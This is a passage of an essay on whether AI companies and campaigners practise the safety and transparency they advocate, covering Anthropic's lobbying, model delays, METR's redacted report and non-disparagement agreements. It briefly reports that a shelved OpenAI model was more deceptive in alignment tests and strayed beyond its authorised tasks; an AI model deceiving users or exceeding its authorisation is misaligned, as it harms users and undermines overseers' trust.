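Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft turned ideas the company had advocated for months into legislative language, and didn't contain everything the company would like to see passed. He called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Mowshowitz answers that a company that circulates a bill tells Congress what it would settle for.

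That seems right, and it makes the draft better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than an essay. The defence department had just punished Anthropic, which gave the company an innocent reason to want a judge between itself and the government, however much it worries about AI. But that doesn't explain why the draft would have the judge weigh the harm on only one side, or why it would prevent regulators from tightening the rules for a technology that Anthropic expects to change very fast.

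Six weeks after the leak, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the law shouldn't protect companies from being sued. The critics had been able to use the company's earlier warnings against its draft, much as Elster would have predicted. In the same essay, Amodei also supports three bills aimed at slowing China, which would restrict the trade in chips or chipmaking equipment. Anthropic would give up little under these bills, so its support can't show much about its willingness to make sacrifices. A better test will be whether it lobbies for a bill that lets the government block models on the terms Amodei described.

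### What they have given up

Soon after TechRadar remarked that nobody had named a delayed model, Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

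By shelving the model, OpenAI lost whatever it had spent on preparing the release and several weeks of sales. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company that cared only about money might also have shelved the original model, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product and could expose its seller to lawsuits. The episode shows that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, which many sceptics doubted, but not that the company would give up a model that customers would love and that seemed dangerous for other reasons.

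In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on controlling superintelligence. *The New Yorker* reported in 2026 that the team got 1 to 2 percent, on ageing hardware, before OpenAI dissolved it in 2024.

Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January, in addition to the pause in releases it had announced. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from developing more capable models to work such as alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. The company could afford it, having raised 81 billion dollars on the stock market eleven days earlier (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). But moving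 the staff is stronger evidence of sincerity than announcing a delay, because a company that only wanted good publicity would have kept its best engineers working on the next product.

Anthropic will also now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. The law that Amodei wants would require 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic has adopted about a sixth to a quarter of the wait it would impose on everyone. This is the sort of easy first step that Johnson's argument favours, though one could mock it for falling so far short of the proposed law. The company should be able to explain why it chose 14 days rather than 30.

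### Whether they would stop if others did

An advocate who won't adopt a limit alone can still offer to adopt it if others do. In an interview at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis was asked whether he would favour a pause if every other company and country paused, and he said he thought so. His answer was honest, but it does not commit Google DeepMind to anything, and even a promise on those terms would lapse if one company or country refused.

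OpenAI made a more definite offer in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project with similar values that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would decide whose values were similar enough, and it has never announced that a rival qualified.

In the November memo, Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to commit to this. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the passage. Like Amodei's promise to stop, the commitment depends on what the company itself believes, even though it sounds absolute. The limits they propose would loosen as confidence in safety grows. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), the education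 researcher Stephen Downes calls this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". He has a point if OpenAI decides when that confidence is justified, but he is too harsh if somebody outside the company decides.

None of these companies has published an offer that its rivals could accept, such as one that names the competitors who must sign, sets a date, and states what the company will stop doing if they all sign. Antitrust law is a partial excuse, but the companies could draft the terms and ask the government to approve them. A company that did so would be much easier to believe.

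### Self-interest without hypocrisy

Amodei could be sincere in calling for a law that would also make Anthropic richer. Karpf considers this possibility in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written as the company was preparing to sell its shares. He is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still doesn't think the head of the leading company should set the pace for everyone. A sincere person can easily overlook the defects of a rule that benefits him. This is a reason to let someone else write the rule, whether or not its advocate is a hypocrite.

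Sacks is right that fixed costs burden small companies more. An audit that costs 10 million dollars takes a thousandth of the revenue of a company that earns 10 billion, and half the revenue of one that earns 20 million. But lawmakers can exempt small companies, as California did when it applied most of SB 53 only to developers with revenues above 500 million dollars. Amodei, quoted in Fortune (2026), says that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". If its bills contain such exemptions, the charge of regulatory capture is much weaker, at least for start-ups.

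Open models are a harder case. A company that publishes its model's weights can't take them back, so regulators couldn't reverse the release and would probably insist on stricter tests beforehand. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that such rules would push smaller developers out of the market and their customers towards companies like Anthropic. They might, but the reason for stricter tests is that nobody can repair a mistake, which would be just as good a reason if Anthropic gained nothing from them. Anthropic could offer to pay for the tests, for instance by supporting a levy on large laboratories to fund the testing of open models. If it opposed the levy, people would have more reason to suspect that it liked the burden on its competitors.

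### Campaigners with ties to AI

Individuals who campaign for limits on AI face smaller versions of these questions, since many of them use AI products every day. This is usually consistent with their campaign, because the rules they want concern the training of more powerful models. The 2023 letter said explicitly that it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general. It would be inconsistent to tell other people to boycott chatbots while using them oneself.

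Employees of AI laboratories who want governments to restrain AI development are helping to do the work they want restrained. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. Bengio's advice to leave suits some of them better than others. If a company could replace an engineer within a month, her resignation would slow it by a month at most, and it would lose someone who might have objected to a bad decision. An irreplaceable researcher would slow it more by leaving, so she has a weaker excuse for staying to build the next model. She could also ask to move to safety work, to which Anthropic has just reassigned more than 100 people.

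The employees who signed the July letter probably pass the cost test in one respect, because many own shares in their companies and a slowdown could make those shares worth less. Whether an outside campaigner who owns AI shares passes depends on the rule she wants. She is arguing against her financial interest if she wants a limit on all frontier training, but not if she wants tests that only the companies she has invested in can afford. In that second case, her listeners would be right to ask which shares she owns.

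## Advocates of transparency who do not disclose

Suppose the lake owner campaigns instead for a rule that would make all ten factories publish how much waste they discharge. She measures her own discharge every week but keeps the figures private. When a parent asks to see them, she says she will publish them when the other nine factories publish theirs.

She gave the same answer about filters, but it is much weaker for disclosure. If she alone fits filters, her customers may move to a dirtier factory, and the lake may gain little. If she alone publishes her figures, parents will know by the evening what comes out of the pipe beside their children's beach, and the factory across the bay can displace almost none of that benefit. Publishing also costs her very little, since she already has the figures.

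A parent can't tell from a single reading which of ten beaches is safest, but publishing one reading may prompt others to publish theirs, as the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981. Suppose ten factories discharge 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 tonnes, and parents assume that a silent factory discharges the average for silent factories. At first that average is 55 tonnes, so the five cleanest factories look better if they publish. The average for the rest then rises to 80, so the factories at 60 and 70 publish too, and this continues until only the dirtiest is silent.

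This works only if people know that the owners have figures, can check those figures, and think worse of owners who don't publish them. Otherwise, an owner who publishes a figure of 40 tonnes may become the only one known to pollute.

### Exemptions that everyone would get

An advocate who withholds something should be able to point to a clause in her proposed rule that would let everyone else withhold it too, because then she is claiming no privilege. If there is no such clause, she should either publish or openly campaign to add one. She could cheat by making the exemption very wide, but a rule that let each factory leave out whatever it considered sensitive would hardly be worth campaigning for.

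SB 53, the California law that Anthropic endorsed in 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. They may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

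A company can support SB 53 and keep a training method secret without contradicting itself, just as a dye factory can report what it discharges without publishing its recipes. But competition is an excuse for withholding only information that a rival could use, and the number of times a company's safeguards failed last year would be of little use to a rival.

Security is a better reason not to disclose, because it would be just as strong if everyone else disclosed. Instructions for getting round a model's biological weapons safeguards are dangerous whoever publishes them. But security seldom justifies hiding the same information from a regulator. Privacy would also remain a valid reason if everyone else disclosed, since SB 53 allows redactions that privacy laws require, but a company can often protect people by removing their names and publishing totals.

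SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but it contains no exemption for facts that might get a company sued. Such an exemption would largely defeat the law's purpose. An advocate who hides an incident on her lawyers' advice is therefore claiming an exemption that the rule she campaigns for would deny to others. She can still object that disclosing alone would give potential plaintiffs evidence against her but not against her rivals.

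A factory owner who campaigns for a law requiring factories to report leaks may be penalized if she is the only one who reports them. If she reports twelve leaks and the other nine factories on the lake report nothing, the local paper will call hers the leakiest. This penalty is the best reason for wanting a law before disclosing. It mostly disappears once everyone reports, so the law needs no exemption for it. But she can reduce the penalty before then by giving her figures to a university that will publish all ten factories' results together, or by letting an inspector read them in private. If she has never considered either, the penalty probably isn't what is stopping her from disclosing.

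### What Anthropic let METR publish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

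Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

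Readers can still see METR's analysis of benchmark scores, in which scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. But other reasonable methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would be only a slight acceleration. Anyone who wants a firmer answer has to trust METR's judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it depends on companies for access, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its access in future.

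Anthropic has a good defence. SB 53 requires a company to say how far it used outside evaluators, but doesn't require it to use any. So Anthropic used an exemption open to every company, in a report it didn't have to allow. It also let METR say that material had been redacted and describe it in general terms. And if AI research is already moving dangerously fast, a company that wants to slow it down shouldn't teach its rivals how to speed up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report, and he wants Congress to subpoena the redacted material.

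Anthropic also does not redact everything it can. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed or cut their review but made no redactions. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a document with five redactions. METR thought that disclosing those passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much.

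But nearly everything a leading company knows about its own research "could accelerate other AI developers", and a company that cared only about its lead would give the same reason. That reason also doesn't explain one omission from Anthropic's August risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above 2 was plausible.

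The public sentence matched the central estimate, so it wasn't false, but the caveat it left out mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public would have learned a good deal from the words "possibly more than 2", which would have been of almost no use to a rival.

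Midway through METR's work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. It may have had a practical reason, but protecting secrets from rivals doesn't explain the decision, because Anthropic could have redacted the result.

### The request from Parliament

In late November, a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company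 was still assessing.

The committee's chair replied the same day. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December, pointing out that a good reason not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that will keep it secret.

Byrne seems to have the better argument. The rules that Anthropic supports distinguish between telling the public and telling the authorities. Under SB 53, companies send California confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Anthropic has also signed the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which gives the EU's AI Office unredacted access to developers' safety frameworks. White could reply that a committee of MPs isn't a regulator with secure storage, and that nobody can undo a leak. But the MPs could read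 the report in a locked room, so the risk of a leak doesn't justify refusing.

White's letter also mentions that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to improve AI. No government could enforce such a limit without seeing measurements of a company's speed. Amodei presumably expects companies to show officials these measurements once there is a law, and showing them to a few officials now would do Anthropic little harm unless they leaked.

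The same reasoning applies to testing. Ruberry (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. A government laboratory isn't a competitor, so Anthropic would need a different reason for declining. White says in the letter that the company values its continuing work with Britain's AI Security Institute.

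### How much the companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of AI companies' openness. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each indicator a company's disclosures satisfied. The indicators cover what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), the model itself, and how people use it. Wan and colleagues asked companies to submit their own reports and gathered the information themselves for six that didn't, including Anthropic.

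The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may come from changes to the indicators and the list of companies, but some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for instance, stopped publishing the computing power and energy it used for training. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic scored 46 and OpenAI 35, and OpenAI satisfied only two indicators that Anthropic didn't.

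IBM's score shows that a company can be far more open than its competitors without waiting for them. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, which like to know what they are buying. It also isn't competing to build the most powerful model, so its secrets are worth less to rivals. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

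A middling score doesn't make Anthropic inconsistent. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and the effects of their models on the world, and SB 53 requires them to publish little of that. The score would count for more against a company that praised transparency in general without saying what it meant. But some gaps are hard to excuse as trade secrets. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its models, even though a model may do well on a test just because it has seen the answers.

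### Agreements that keep staff quiet

When OpenAI started in 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance there, refused to sign even though he thought it would cost him most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise.

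None of the usual exemptions covers an agreement not to criticize a former employer. A confidentiality clause can protect a training method, but a ban on criticism stops a former employee from calling the company careless even if she reveals no secrets. It also misleads people who take her silence to mean she has no complaints.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms, though milder ones than OpenAI's. In July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on LessWrong that some of its severance agreements had included promises not to disparage the company. He said that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission, that it was removing the terms, and that it wouldn't enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. Anthropic acted after the scandal at OpenAI, and McCandlish was answering a public complaint. Even so, he named the practice and said what was wrong with it, which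 is more than the company did when it withdrew its pledge to pause.

Under SB 53, companies may no longer stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities. It doesn't protect everyone who publicly criticises a former employer, so a company that gives up non-disparagement agreements altogether goes further than the law requires.

### Campaigners with secret donors

The Sixteen Thirty Fund, a progressive American group, spent about $400 million in 2020 without naming its donors. It had also lobbied for the For the People Act, a bill that would have required such groups to name donors who gave $10,000 or more and whose money they might spend on elections. Amy Kurtz, who ran the fund, told critics that it supported reform but would follow existing law in the meantime to level the playing field.

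The bill had no exemption for groups that wanted to keep up with their opponents, so the fund has to defend its secrecy by pointing to what it would lose by disclosing first. That risk is real, because donors who want to stay anonymous can easily give to another group. Disclosure might therefore drive the money away without telling the public where it went. This makes secret donations more like the waste in the lake than the figures in the owner's drawer. The defence still requires the fund to keep working for the bill and not to condemn conservative groups for keeping their donors secret. The fund could also ask its donors for permission to name them, since some would probably agree.

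The TaxPayers' Alliance, a British campaign group, names highly paid council officials and publishes what they earn, but doesn't name its own donors. It is easier to defend against a charge of inconsistency, because it wants public bodies to account for taxpayers' money, and its donors' money is private. Readers of its research may still want to know who paid for it, but that is an argument for a wider rule than the one it campaigns for.

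Public First Action, which received 20 million dollars from Anthropic, wants AI companies to be open about how they manage risks, but the law doesn't require it to name its own donors. By announcing its gift, Anthropic itself told voters about the largest interest they were likely to ask about.

### When candour costs too much

O'Brien and Whelan agree that candour removes much of the complaint against someone who doesn't practise what she preaches, but they don't think campaigners must always be candid. Opponents exploit admissions, and people who disagree deeply may find it easier to work together if they don't tell one another everything. Sometimes candour would also reveal something private. The politician who opposes private schools may have sent her child to one that teaches children with severe disabilities, and she shouldn't have to say so.

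Some advocates of transparency who do not disclose think that demands for disclosure fall especially hard on women. Carol Sanger, a legal scholar, has argued that people should talk about abortion more openly, but she has refused to tell interviewers whether she has had one. If women had to answer that question before anyone would listen, only those willing to give up their privacy could take part in the debate.

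Sanger isn't asking for a law that would make other women answer the question. If she were, she would need to explain why she shouldn't have to answer it herself. O'Brien and Whelan's argument is therefore a better defence of people who campaign about private subjects than of people who campaign for compulsory disclosure.

The privacy argument also applies to an organisation, but mainly through the people in it. A company has no private life of its own, but its records may contain details of other people's families or medical histories. In 1958, the US Supreme Court ruled that Alabama couldn't make the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, hand over its membership list. Some members had lost their jobs or received threats when their membership became known. The For the People Act contained an exemption for donors who would face serious threats or reprisals, though not for wealthy donors who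 merely wanted to avoid awkward questions. A group could therefore support the bill and still protect donors who were at risk.

O'Brien and Whelan's point about opponents who exploit admissions applies directly to organisations, as does their conclusion that an advocate may speak without first revealing everything. Anthropic can argue for transparency whatever it withholds, and its arguments may be good. The Commons committee left it free to argue, but asked to see measurements of a technology that the company itself says may be moving too fast. Those measurements contain no details of anyone's private life.
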